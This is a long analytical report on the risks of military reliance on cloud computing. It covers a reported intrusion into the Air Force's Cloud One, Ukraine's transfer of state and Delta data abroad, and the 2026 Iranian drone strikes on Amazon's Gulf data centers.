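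One source also said that the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote. In theory, the hackers could have used this access to check whether aircraft were fit to fly or where spare parts were going. Reuters could not establish whether they did, who they were, how far they got or whether they stole anything.

The known disruption came after the discovery, when the Air Force paused work to move more back-office programs onto Cloud One. It also blocked updates to programs already there, so staff could not apply fixes for a new batch of serious software flaws that technology companies were disclosing at the time. Some users lost their administrator rights. Reuters did not report that any program already running had stopped or that the hackers had touched the air defense or munitions programs.

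If the munitions system had one copy in Virginia and another in Oregon, an enemy attacking with missiles would have to hit both sites, and a backup elsewhere might still survive. A hacker who gained administrator access to the system's cloud accounts could delete both copies in minutes, along with any backups that the same access allowed them to erase. With broad enough access, the hacker could do the same to other programs that share nothing with the munitions system except the cloud platform.

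How far an intruder can get depends on how the owner has divided those powers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle each have a separate control plane, and the report does not identify which one the hackers reached. They may instead have reached a management layer that the Air Force runs above all four, which would expose more programs than a break-in at one company. Secret and Top Secret regions have their own controls and no connection to the public internet, so the hackers would probably have needed another way into those regions.

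An intrusion can also cause harm without destroying anything. An enemy that stole munitions records would know where American bombs are stored, even after the Air Force restored its systems from a backup. Altered records could be worse, because a base might plan around missiles that it doesn't have. The Air Force may also have to treat working programs as suspect until investigators know what the hackers changed, a problem that is less likely after a bombing.

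### Working without the cloud

Programs that run on local machines would be the least affected by the loss of a distant data center. Some American units have such machines, and some ships will get them under the Navy's cloud orders. In September the Army awarded Palantir and Anduril, a weapons maker, $192 million in orders for TITAN, a field station that gathers and processes intelligence near the front. The Army expects to receive eight over 18 months, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase*. Amazon has also chosen Anduril to supply hardware that runs its cloud services where connections are poor or absent, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Anduril Selected as AWS Preferred Edge Provider for Defense*. Mazol described Pentagon plans to add government-owned data centers, computing inside important theaters of war, and containers of servers that could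 go forward with the troops.

That is a small reserve for now compared with Maven's 100,000 users. Mazol called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges because the secure machines it needs are expensive. Since the Pentagon is short of secure computing even on an ordinary day, it is unlikely to have much idle in a second region, although it may have set some aside for emergencies.

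A local server also holds only the data that reached it before the link failed. The stored position of a bridge will still be right next month, but that of a mobile missile launcher could be wrong within the hour. A ship would then need its own drones or radar to find the launcher again.

Armed forces planned for broken communications long before they used the cloud. American Army units list four ways to pass a message in a PACE plan, which stands for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A headquarters might start with Maven and fall back to text chat, then voice radio, then a courier. Under Army doctrine, commanders should also explain the purpose of an operation so that subordinates can carry on sensibly if orders stop coming. The Army calls this mission command, and the Air Force added the same idea to its basic doctrine in 2021.

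Air operations also have some slack. Planners usually start planning a day's missions about three days ahead and issue them in a document called the air tasking order. Squadrons that already have the next day's order can fly it even if the planners' computers fail overnight. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Navy's carriers could not receive the order electronically, so aircraft flew copies out to them.

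These methods let a force keep fighting, but they carry far less information. If an operator needed two minutes to read one target over the radio and hear it repeated back, 1,000 targets would occupy a channel for more than 33 hours. A headquarters would have to choose the few dozen that mattered most.

Planning by hand also takes people. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If 20 people with Maven do the work of 2,000, a headquarters that has come to depend on those 20 can't quickly bring back the rest. It isn't known whether commands have cut their targeting staff that far. The exercises also don't show how well the smaller team would cope without Maven, since CSIS cites no matching test with it switched off.

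The older tools may be disappearing too. Stanley said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (U.S. Army) reports that Maven also automates tasks that the Army did on an earlier command-post system. The Marine Corps now requires units to file situation reports through an app inside Maven. These changes save time while Maven is working, but they make an outage worse unless units keep the old methods and practise them.

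A corps that works out how to run a targeting cell on radios and paper might never pass the method on to other units. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons, of which Maven is now a central part. CSIS reports that the auditors found no framework to guide the effort and little awareness of what different parts of the military had learned from experiments.

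### Which functions would suffer first

No published test compares how losing the cloud would affect command, intelligence and logistics. The ranking below is an inference from what the programs do and what their users could use instead. It assumes a long outage that also makes the backup copies unavailable.

| Function | When trouble starts | What still works | Likely state after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
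| Intelligence | Minutes, for moving targets | Local sensors and lists of fixed targets | Far fewer new targets, more of them out of date |
| Command | Minutes for air defense, hours to days for most other work | Radio, couriers and orders already issued | Slower, with units often working separately |
| Logistics | Days to weeks | Local counts, telephones and paper records | Shortages in some places and unused stock in others |

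Intelligence would be affected first and, in the first weeks, worst. It depends most on combining many sources quickly, which is the work people do slowest by hand. As a crude estimate, dividing by CSIS's tenfold figure would cut 340 targets a day to 34. The real number could be lower if trained staff have left, or higher if planners had a long target list ready, but the force could still strike in either case.

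Command would be affected next. Most units could keep following existing orders, and a commander with a working radio could issue new ones. Large operations would be harder, because a late or garbled message could disrupt a strike that needs tankers, jamming aircraft and bombers to arrive together. Air defense is the part of command most likely to fail outright. If operators lost the combined radar picture, each battery or fighter might still have its own radar, but a cruise missile could pass between them before anyone worked out its path from voice reports.

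Logistics would fail last, but its failure could do the most damage. An air base can fly for days on the parts and bombs it already has. Once those run out, aircraft stay on the ground however good the target list is, so operations from that base stop rather than just slow down. But a logistics staff has days or weeks to prevent this by telephoning other bases, counting stock by hand and shipping extra of everything, which is wasteful but works. An enemy that destroyed only the supply software would have to wait for the effect, and American forces could retaliate in the meantime.

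## Ukraine's transfer of state and military data abroad from 2022

American forces can keep a second copy of a program a thousand miles away within the United States, but in February 2022 Russian missiles could reach every part of Ukraine. The Ukrainian government therefore put copies of its data in other countries, beginning with civilian records. A year later, it also allowed copies of Delta, the software Ukrainian commanders use to follow the battle, to be kept abroad.

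### The law and the first missile strike

Ukrainian law had long required most government data, and some private data, to stay on servers inside the country. A week before the invasion, the government still ran entirely on servers in its own buildings, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). On February 17, parliament passed a law on cloud services that would let the government move state data out of those buildings and abroad.

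This law, which most accounts credit for the transfer, took effect only on September 16, 2022, according to a later analysis by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Two earlier measures seem to have provided the legal basis until then. The cabinet issued a resolution on March 12 about running state information systems under martial law, and parliament then adopted Law 7152, which let state bodies use cloud servers abroad, as the Verkhovna Rada's *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law* (2022) records. Some copying probably began before any of these measures, since Amazon's equipment was in Ukraine by February 27.

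Russia fired cruise missiles at a government data center early in the invasion. White's *How the cloud saved Ukraine's data from Russian attacks* dates the strike to dawn on February 24 and says the data had left a week earlier. The suppliers' dates conflict with this account. Amazon had delivered nothing yet, and Microsoft describes a transfer that took up to ten weeks, although its president, Brad Smith, has also said that 16 of 17 ministries moved "within days" (quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft says Ukraine conflict is 'the first hybrid war'*). If the missiles did land on the first morning, most state data probably had no copy abroad, and the government relied on its other servers in Ukraine for the first days. The strike is good evidence that Russia wanted to destroy government data centers, but weaker evidence that the cloud saved the data stored in this one.

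### Three storage devices by way of Kraków

On the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell, who runs Amazon's work with governments, had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador at the embassy in London. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud*, they listed on paper the records the state most needed to save. These included the population register, land and property ownership, tax payments, bank and education records, and anti-corruption databases.

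Amazon then sent three Snowballs from Dublin to Kraków in Poland. A Snowball is a rugged, suitcase-sized computer that customers use to move data in bulk. Each holds up to 80 terabytes, according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022). The Snowballs reached Kraków on Saturday morning, and Ukrainians took them over the border. By early Sunday they were at their destinations, Amazon reports.

Ukrainian staff copied the data from government servers onto the devices in encrypted form. Much of the data then went to Amazon's data centers over secure network links, while the loaded devices went back to the company. Maxwell declined to tell The Stack how the devices left Ukraine, citing security.

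Three full Snowballs hold 240 terabytes, about 2 percent of the 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) that Amazon eventually reported. Most of the data therefore probably left over Ukraine's internet connections to the west, unless the devices made dozens of trips or many more followed. PrivatBank, which serves 40 percent of the population, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes off 3,500 Ukrainian servers in less than 45 days. Sending that much over a network would take more than 8 gigabits per second for the whole period.

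### How much moved

The totals grew during 2022. Nearly all of them come from the suppliers or from Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister who worked with them. Futurescot published some of Amazon's earlier figures in a 2022 article that Amazon sponsored. Fedorov's count from February 2025 appears in dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*.

| Source | Date | What had moved |
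|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | June 2022 | Systems from 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and companies |
| Futurescot | Later in 2022 | Data from 27 ministries and 18 universities, in 61 government migrations |
| Amazon | Page updated April 2023 | Over 10 petabytes from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies, with 100 government migrations |
| dev.ua | February 2025 | More than 100 state registers and other systems |

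These figures can't be added together, because a ministry could use both Microsoft and Amazon. The sources also differ on the number of ministries: Smith gives 17 and Amazon gives 27. The 10-petabyte figure is hard to date. It appears in a passage about the fourth month of the war, but Amazon revised the page the following April, and the Los Angeles Times printed the same total in December 2022. PrivatBank alone may account for two-fifths of the 10 petabytes.

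The totals also mix live systems with backups, which are slower to bring back into use. Some services clearly ran from abroad. *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* (Jarnecki, 2025) describes Diia, an app that gives Ukrainians digital passports and more than 130 government services. It had 19.8 million users by December 2023, and its data was stored in clouds outside the country. (Amazon supported Jarnecki's research.) But the move was still incomplete in December 2025, when the digital ministry surveyed public bodies that use cloud services and found that 39 percent kept backups in the cloud and 35 percent kept registers or databases there.

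### Which data could leave

Cabinet resolution 1500, dated December 30, 2022, set fuller rules for civilian data. It barred state secrets and information for official use from foreign clouds. To store other records there, the owner of a register needed the consent of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, which had ten working days to answer. Confidential backups had to stay encrypted, with the keys available only to the register's owner and administrators. Owners also had to make encrypted copies on separate physical media, which would protect the data if a cloud supplier failed or closed the account.

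The resolution required owners to move their data back to Ukraine within six months of the end of martial law. In February 2025 the government dropped this requirement, dev.ua reports, so registers can now stay abroad after the war.

Losing the tax or land register would make Ukraine harder to govern and, in time, harder to finance, but it would not immediately stop artillery units from firing. Moving civilian data abroad therefore protected Ukraine's ability to sustain a long war much more than its ability to strike back right away.

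Military systems needed separate permission to use clouds abroad. On February 4, 2023, the cabinet approved the Delta system for the defense forces and allowed it to run in a cloud outside Ukraine to protect it from missiles and cyberattacks, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt of Ukraine decides to introduce Delta system in Defense Forces*. A later law, number 10062, allowed the defense ministry's systems in general to use clouds in NATO countries. BRDO's *Digitization of the army* (2024) reports that the president had signed it by April 3, 2024.

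Ukraine kept its register of conscripts in the country, presumably because officials feared a leak more than a missile strike. The Odessa Journal's *Ukraine will be able to host its IT systems in the "clouds"* reports that a deputy defense minister stressed that the register would remain on Ukrainian territory. Russia can therefore still target the servers that hold it, whereas the map of the front is hosted in other countries.

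### What Delta does for commanders

Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. The defense ministry took it over in 2023, and it now does for Ukraine roughly what Maven does for American forces.

When a drone crew spots a howitzer, they mark it on the map with a picture, its type and the source of the report. A brigade commander can open the same map on a tablet and contact the crew to check the sighting. The brigade's drone operators then book a flight in Mission Control, a shared timetable that keeps Ukrainian crews from jamming one another or hunting the same target. Other units can watch the strike on live video.

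CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes the system as it was in late 2024. Troops reported more than 600,000 enemy objects a month and planned about 106,000 drone missions. An AI program called Avengers picked out some 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week from video.

All of Delta's data sits on servers in foreign countries, according to CSIS. RUSI's *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO* adds that these are public cloud servers, which Ukraine's military neither owns nor operates. The army has since come to rely more heavily on them. In August 2025 the defense minister announced that Delta would become "the only source for all data exchange" in the armed forces, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU*. By December the defense ministry counted more than 200,000 users.

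That makes Delta much closer to a retaliatory asset than any civilian register. Losing it would not stop Ukraine's artillery from firing, though. CSIS reports that many artillery units use a separate program, Kropyva, which shares data with Delta but is not fully integrated with it. A brigade that lost its connection to Delta would still have its own drones, but it would no longer see what other brigades found.

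### Why the transfer worked

Ukraine had some warning. Maxwell had worked with its officials for years before the invasion, and by January 2022 he could see it coming. When it began, he and the officials already knew whom to contact. A government surprised by a first strike might have to find a supplier and agree on terms after its servers had been destroyed.

The suppliers were also willing to help and could afford to. Amazon had no business in Russia to lose. Microsoft had committed $107 million in free technology services by June 2022, and Amazon had spent about $75 million on its whole Ukrainian effort by December. Both gained publicity, and Amazon gained at least one lasting customer, PrivatBank, whose head of IT said the bank meant to stay in the cloud after the war. Company leaders had no obligation to help, and Lawfare calls their early decisions pivotal.

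Data stored abroad is useful only to people who can connect to it. *Insights from the Ukrainian Cyber Battlefield* (Chochtoulas, 2023) recounts how a cyberattack around the start of the invasion disabled most modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat, and the Ukrainian military lost its satellite communications. SpaceX's Starlink, which provides internet access through thousands of small satellites, quickly filled the gap. Microsoft's *Old assumptions won't protect us* describes a state grid operator that had moved its systems to Microsoft's cloud before Russia bombed its data center. The operator's staff drove around the country with satellite dishes on their cars and kept the grid balanced from the cars.

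Ukraine's geography also helped, because it has land borders with four NATO members and cables can run west along many routes. The same plan would be riskier for an island that depends on a few undersea cables. Maxwell has said that several governments asked Amazon about foreign backups, and that interest from East Asia was keen.

Finally, Russia did not want to attack the hosts. Fedorov told an Amazon conference that Russian missiles "can't destroy the cloud", but Iran's drones later showed in the Gulf that a cloud company's buildings burn like any others. The European sites were no stronger. To hit one in a NATO country, Russia would have had to attack a member of the alliance and risk a war with all of it. (Russia's own large technology companies had no such shield when Ukraine struck data centers of Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte in October 2026.)

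This protection is a form of deterrence, and it would fail if Russia decided that depriving Ukraine's commanders of data was worth a wider war. The host country's citizens share the risk, because their banks and hospitals may rent servers in the same buildings. Deterrence also does little against hackers, who can attack across borders with much less risk of starting a war. By June 2022 Microsoft had detected Russian attempts to break into 128 organizations in 42 countries outside Ukraine, and 29 percent of the attempts it identified had succeeded.

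### The price of depending on others

Chochtoulas describes the transfer as Ukraine trading some sovereignty over its data for protection. Encryption limits what a supplier can read, but it doesn't stop the supplier from closing an account.

Israel's experience shows that a supplier may cut off services to a military. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft data centers in the Netherlands and Ireland. The Guardian put the Israeli military data in the Netherlands alone at 11,500 terabytes, about as much as Amazon reported moving for all its Ukrainian customers. On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry, because it does not allow its technology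 to be used for mass surveillance of civilians. The unit had several weeks between the first reports and the cutoff, and had apparently moved the recordings out in August. The Guardian's sources expected them to go to Amazon, so the unit probably kept its archive. A force that lost access in the middle of a battle could be worse off than one that lost a data center, because every copy held with that supplier would become unreachable at once.

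Ukraine has some protection against this because it owns Delta's software, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes partly to a wish for direct sovereign control over its command systems. Ukraine should therefore be able to move Delta to another company's servers, but someone has to prepare those servers first. Jarnecki considers some common fears about foreign clouds overstated, including the fear of an American law that can compel American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. He takes dependence and political exposure more seriously. Both concerns apply to Ukraine, since the companies that helped it most are American and a change of policy in Washington could affect several of them at once.

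The satellite link is also under foreign control. In late 2026 The Kyiv Independent reported, citing military sources, that speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, were hampering Ukraine's medium-range strikes. The restrictions applied only in Russian-occupied territory, where those strikes take place. The Atlantic Council (2026) imagines a more complete failure, in which a swarm of strike drones loses its connection to the cloud. The drones continue to follow their old instructions, but the Russian guns they were sent to hit have already moved. No such failure had occurred when the analysis was published.

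Ukraine's government plans to move its most sensitive civilian systems back to Ukraine or keep them there. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років*, a draft plan for cloud services from 2026 to 2031, would put state secrets and critical data in a national cloud of underground or hardened data centers. It would spread less sensitive systems among several commercial suppliers, partly to avoid depending on any one of them. The defense ministry sets its own rules for military systems, so the plan would not by itself move Delta.

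Backups of the critical data would go abroad to "data embassies", either in Ukraine's diplomatic buildings or in data centers that a partner state agrees to treat as inviolable. Estonia has one in Luxembourg under an agreement signed in June 2017. According to Jarnecki, it stores backups but runs no live services, and it would not take over automatically if the servers in Estonia failed. Ukraine's draft goes further and calls for backing up the computing environment along with the data, so that services can restart quickly. This may be necessary because the main copies would be back in Ukraine, where Russian missiles hit data centers in 2026.

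## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf, March 2026

Ukraine's data was fairly safe from missiles when stored abroad because Russia did not want a war with the host countries, but Iran was willing to attack countries that hosted data centers. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Those states included the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which both host American bases and Amazon cloud regions.

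### The afternoon of March 1

At about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time, "objects" struck an Amazon data center in the Emirates and started a fire, according to an Amazon notice cited in MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Units in Bahrain, UAE Face Connectivity Issues Says Report* (2026). Some analyses, including RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, put the strike before sunrise. Amazon gave the time as 4:30 a.m. Pacific, which these analyses may have mistaken for local time.

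The damaged zone lost power, and a second zone in the Emirates soon did too. Amazon at first attributed the second failure to a "localised power issue", according to The New Arab's *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'*. The Stack reports that Amazon first mentioned drones nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble. Amazon then said drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates, and another had hit close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it.

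RUSI, a British defense think tank, considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the two Emirati sites, because its drones can easily hit something as large as a data center. Just Security is less sure about Bahrain, where the drone may have narrowly missed the data center or been aimed at something else.

The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting ruined more equipment. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* cites internal reporting that one site lost 14 racks of servers and had problems with others. A large data center can hold thousands of racks, so the explosion and fire probably destroyed only a small part of the computing capacity directly. But the cooling also failed, and servers overheat within minutes without it. HostingAdvice's *AWS Warns Customers to Move Workloads After Drone Strikes* cites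 a Business Insider report that Amazon had to take racks offline and evacuate staff. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment notes that an attacker can shut down a whole data center by destroying some of its chillers, which usually stand in the open.

### How losing two zones defeated the design

The strikes took two of the Emirates region's three availability zones offline, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon designs its regions to survive the loss of one zone.

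A bank that follows Amazon's usual advice keeps its main database in one zone and a standby in another. The region's three zones allow three such pairs, and only banks that used the two damaged zones lost both databases. If customers were spread evenly across the pairs, about a third of those with a standby would have had no working database in the region. Amazon has not published the actual distribution.

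Customers with a surviving database could still run short of servers. The customer in the earlier example, who pays for nine servers to be sure of six, would have had three left. It could try to start three more in the last zone, but it would be competing with everyone else for the servers there. Some databases keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only when two copies confirm it. With two zones down, such a database has to stop accepting changes even though one copy is undamaged. Tom's Hardware lists failures in Amazon's server rental, file storage and database services across the region.

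The design assumes that zones fail independently. If an accident had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of disabling any given zone in a year, the chance of separate accidents disabling two particular zones in the same year would be 1 in 10,000. But the distance between zones offers little protection against long-range drones. An enemy that can hit one building with a drone can send a second drone to the next building, so the second failure is no longer rare.

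Bahrain lost only one zone on March 1, and the design seems to have worked much better there. By the next day, some Amazon services had moved traffic to the other zones and were recovering, according to a copy of Amazon's status page kept by the monitoring service IsDown (2026). Servers and disks in the damaged zone were still down.

### Banks, payments and the move to other regions

The failures interrupted everyday services in the Gulf. The large Emirati banks Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported problems, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan and the ride and delivery app Careem.

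Many of the smaller companies recovered quickly by moving to Amazon regions in Europe, the United States or Asia. When the business newsletter EnterpriseAM reported on the drone strikes, Careem, Hubpay, Alaan, the delivery app Talabat and the trading app Sarwa were working again, but Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact center were still down. EnterpriseAM had also moved its website, and its staff had filled in missing data by hand from local systems. A bank has more to move than a newsletter and may need a regulator's permission to send customers' records abroad.

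Accounts differ on how far the disruption spread. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) described it as localized and limited compared with Amazon's past software failures, while *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) called it regional and global. Nearly all the companies named in press reports serve the Gulf, which fits Chan's description better. The main exception is Snowflake, an American data company, but the disruption may have affected only customers who used it in the Gulf.

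Amazon told customers in the Emirates to restore from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", 404 Media reported. On March 2, it told customers in Bahrain who needed to recover immediately that they could restart in another region or in one of Bahrain's two undamaged zones. Those who chose a Bahraini zone had to move again within weeks unless they had already left.

Moving work out of the region also depended on undersea cables. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor who runs Zephr.xyz, warned in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* that the region has few international fiber routes, and that attacks on them could make it hard to shift work elsewhere. Enough routes evidently kept working in March for customers to leave.

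### From months of repairs to permanent loss

Bahrain suffered less than the Emirates on March 1 but ended up worse off, because Iran kept attacking it. An analysis published by Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report of another drone strike on an Amazon site there on April 1. In an internal memo from about that time, Amazon described zones in both regions as "hard down", meaning completely unavailable, and gave no date for repairs, Morales reports in *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai*. In April Bahrain lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline.

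| Date in 2026 | Emirates region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Two of three zones down | One of three zones down |
| April | Some work still running, but Amazon urges customers to leave | Second zone fails and the region goes offline |
| July | No new attack on Amazon reported | Iran claims to have destroyed an Amazon site with cruise missiles |
| September 15 | Amazon gives up on data held only in one zone | Amazon gives up on data held only in the region |

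Iran's July claim to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site has weaker support than the earlier strikes. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed in July. Iranian state media then said that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs Iran's missile program, had destroyed the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. Amazon had not yet published an update on the site.

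Amazon said on September 15 that in the Emirates it could not restore data and resources held only in mec1-az2, the first zone hit, and that it was still working on the other two zones. In Bahrain it could not restore anything held only in the region, which means all three zones, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Iran Strikes On Amazon Data Centers Caused Permanent Loss of Customer Data* (2026). The loss therefore extends to four zones, each with one or more data centers. Amazon did not say which attacks caused it, so it is unclear whether the July missiles contributed.

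A company whose main database was in mec1-az2 could still have a usable standby in another Emirati zone, but a company in Bahrain needed a copy outside the country because a standby in another zone there was no help. Amazon said in a notice quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) that most customers had already restored their systems elsewhere. The notice did not give the number of customers who lost data or the amount they lost.

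Neither region has a date for full recovery. Amazon said it was replacing equipment in the Emirates and would report again in the coming months. It promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

Amazon could easily afford the immediate cost. It stopped billing customers in both regions and reportedly gave them $150 million in credits. That equals about eight hours of revenue for its cloud business, which took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Replacing the buildings and machines will cost more.

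### Iran's stated reason and the evidence for it

Iran's Fars news agency said that the IRGC had attacked the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, as Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports. This is an odd reason to bomb a building. Just Security's analysts could not see how an explosion would reveal what the computers were doing. Iran may have hoped to watch for signs of trouble in American or Israeli operations afterwards. Even so, the wording suggests that Iran did not know the answer when it attacked, and RUSI considers it highly unlikely that it did. (Whether an attacker may act on that little knowledge is a legal question.)

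The IRGC also gave a firmer reason for attacking Amazon: its support for the American military. Amazon does provide that support, through JWCC and its classified regions, but a contract with Amazon does not show that the military used these buildings.

Known American practice suggests that the military's most sensitive work was hosted elsewhere. Pentagon rules require cloud companies to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an authorized official allows an exception, and the damaged sites were not on American bases. Just Security's analysts knew of no exception for the Gulf. Gorman told DefenseScoop that Amazon keeps its classified, IL4 and IL5 work in the United States, but that the Gulf sites could have held "contractor and non-operational data".

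Speed is one reason the military might have wanted an exception. Data from the Gulf takes longer to reach Virginia than Bahrain, and forces using AI in a fast operation may want computing nearby. According to Just Security, any military use of the sites was therefore more likely to involve running AI than storing files. This is a guess based on what would be useful, and no public source shows that the military ran AI there.

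The data centers may also have served Gulf defense ministries or police. Amazon's publicity indicates that Bahrain had moved about 85 percent of its government data to the local Amazon region since 2019, and that Amazon's Emirati sites also hosted government work. DefenseScoop does not identify any defense ministry or police force among the users.

No source reports a loss to American operations either. DefenseScoop asked Amazon whether the sites hosted American military work, and a spokesperson pointed the outlet to the company's public status page. The Pentagon did not immediately reply. The Intercept could not establish whether the strikes had hindered American, Israeli or Gulf forces.

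This silence is poor evidence for either view. Admitting that the strikes had interrupted military work would have told Iran which buildings to hit again. A truthful denial would have done no harm at the time, but it would have made the next refusal to comment look like an admission. Officials who want to keep such disruptions secret therefore have to stay silent in both cases. Iran had more reason to speak, since proof of military use would have helped its case abroad. The absence of such proof counts slightly against its claim, though Iran might withhold proof that came from a spy or an intercepted message.

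The number of American strikes gives a rough check on whether American targeting depended on Amazon's Gulf data centers. The pace fell after the first day of the war, around the time the drones hit Amazon, but the long list of targets prepared for that first day would explain the drop by itself. The pace then held roughly steady into early April, while the condition of Amazon's Gulf regions worsened. If the sites had been essential to American targeting, the pace should have fallen further. A smaller loss, such as one to a supply program, would not show up in these figures.

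Iran also had reasons to attack that did not depend on the data centers doing military work. The Emirates had spent years attracting technology companies with cheap energy and a reputation for safety. RUSI argues that the strikes damaged that reputation and put pressure on an American industry that matters to the stock market. Gorman likewise saw the drones as a political and economic weapon. There is some evidence that this worked. Pure DC, a British data center operator, paused its investments in the region after one of its Emirati sites was damaged. By September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its planned share of a giant complex in the Emirates, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, though the delay may have other causes.

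The simplest explanation is that the data centers were easy to hit. They were large and fragile, and had no air defenses of their own. According to Georgia Tech's analysis, Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels. Only four had struck data centers by early April.

### Strikes in Tehran and threats against American companies

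Early on March 11, a missile hit a building on Haghani Street in Tehran owned by Bank Sepah, a large state bank. The Jerusalem Post reported that the building was the bank's data center and that the bank handles most of the pay for Iran's armed forces and the IRGC. Iran International, a London broadcaster opposed to the Iranian government, called the building a "digital security center" in *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). It also said the bank had been processing military pay at the time.

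Iranian accounts confirm the strike but describe the building differently. A military spokesperson called it a bank branch, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026), and a semi-official news agency quoted by CGTN (2026) called it an administrative building. Both sides had an interest in their own description, since a data center used to pay soldiers sounds like a more justifiable target than a bank branch. The building could also have served more than one of these purposes.

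The evidence is therefore strong that a missile hit a Bank Sepah building, but only moderate that the building was a data center. Iranian media blamed the United States and Israel, but according to Georgia Tech's analysis, one of the two "apparently" fired the missile. The effect on pay is also uncertain, because an apparent cyberattack had disrupted Bank Sepah's services the day before, and customers' trouble on March 11 may have had little to do with the missile.

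The evidence for a second strike on a Tehran data center is weaker. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centers in the city, one reportedly linked to the IRGC. It does not name the second site or say when the attack happened.

Iran used the bank strike to justify a longer list of targets. Its central military command said the enemy had given it "free rein" to attack American and Israeli banks and economic centers in the region, according to AFP's *Iran military says will hit US, Israeli economic targets in region* (2026). The Tasnim news agency, which is close to the IRGC, then named about 30 sites, including offices, data centers and research facilities. The companies involved were Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM, Oracle and Palantir, according to NDTV.

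On March 31 Iranian state media repeated the threat against a broader group of American companies. Georgia Tech's analysis lists Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Oracle, Intel, HP, IBM, Cisco, Dell, Palantir and Nvidia. Several mainly make computers or chips, so Iran's threats now extended beyond companies that run clouds for armed forces.

Iran made its threats in public, but the evidence that it carried them out is uneven. The reported drone strike on Amazon in Bahrain came the next day and fits Amazon's account of losing a second zone there in April. On April 2, Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai. Morales presents that attack as fact, but Georgia Tech's analysis reports it only as an Iranian claim. The attack remains unproven without a statement from Oracle or the Emirati authorities, or pictures of the damage.

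### Did the strikes weaken anyone's ability to fight back?

It is not known whether Amazon's data centers handled military work. The Pentagon's rules make it unlikely that they handled sensitive American military work, but they could well have stored contractors' files, and the Gulf states' own forces may have used the data centers.

Users could have moved any military work in these data centers in time only if they could tolerate a delay or had prepared for one. Careem and several other companies were running again within days, so a military program with a recent backup abroad could probably have done the same. Users in Bahrain had about a month between the first damage and the loss of the region, which was ample time to move a supply database. An air defense program in the two damaged Emirati zones would have needed a working copy in another region before March 1. Users could not move data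 that existed only in mec1-az2 or in Bahrain once the machines holding it had failed.

American forces could fight back without the Gulf data centers. In July, when Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline for about three months, they bombed an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin in Iran and attacked IRGC units that had struck American troops in Jordan. These attacks might have been easier with the data centers running.

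Less is known about the Emirates and Bahrain. Their air defenses stopped most of what Iran fired during the first weeks of the war, which suggests the defenses did not rely heavily on Amazon's local regions. Comparing interception rates before and after March 1 would be a better test, but Georgia Tech's analysis gives only the overall result.

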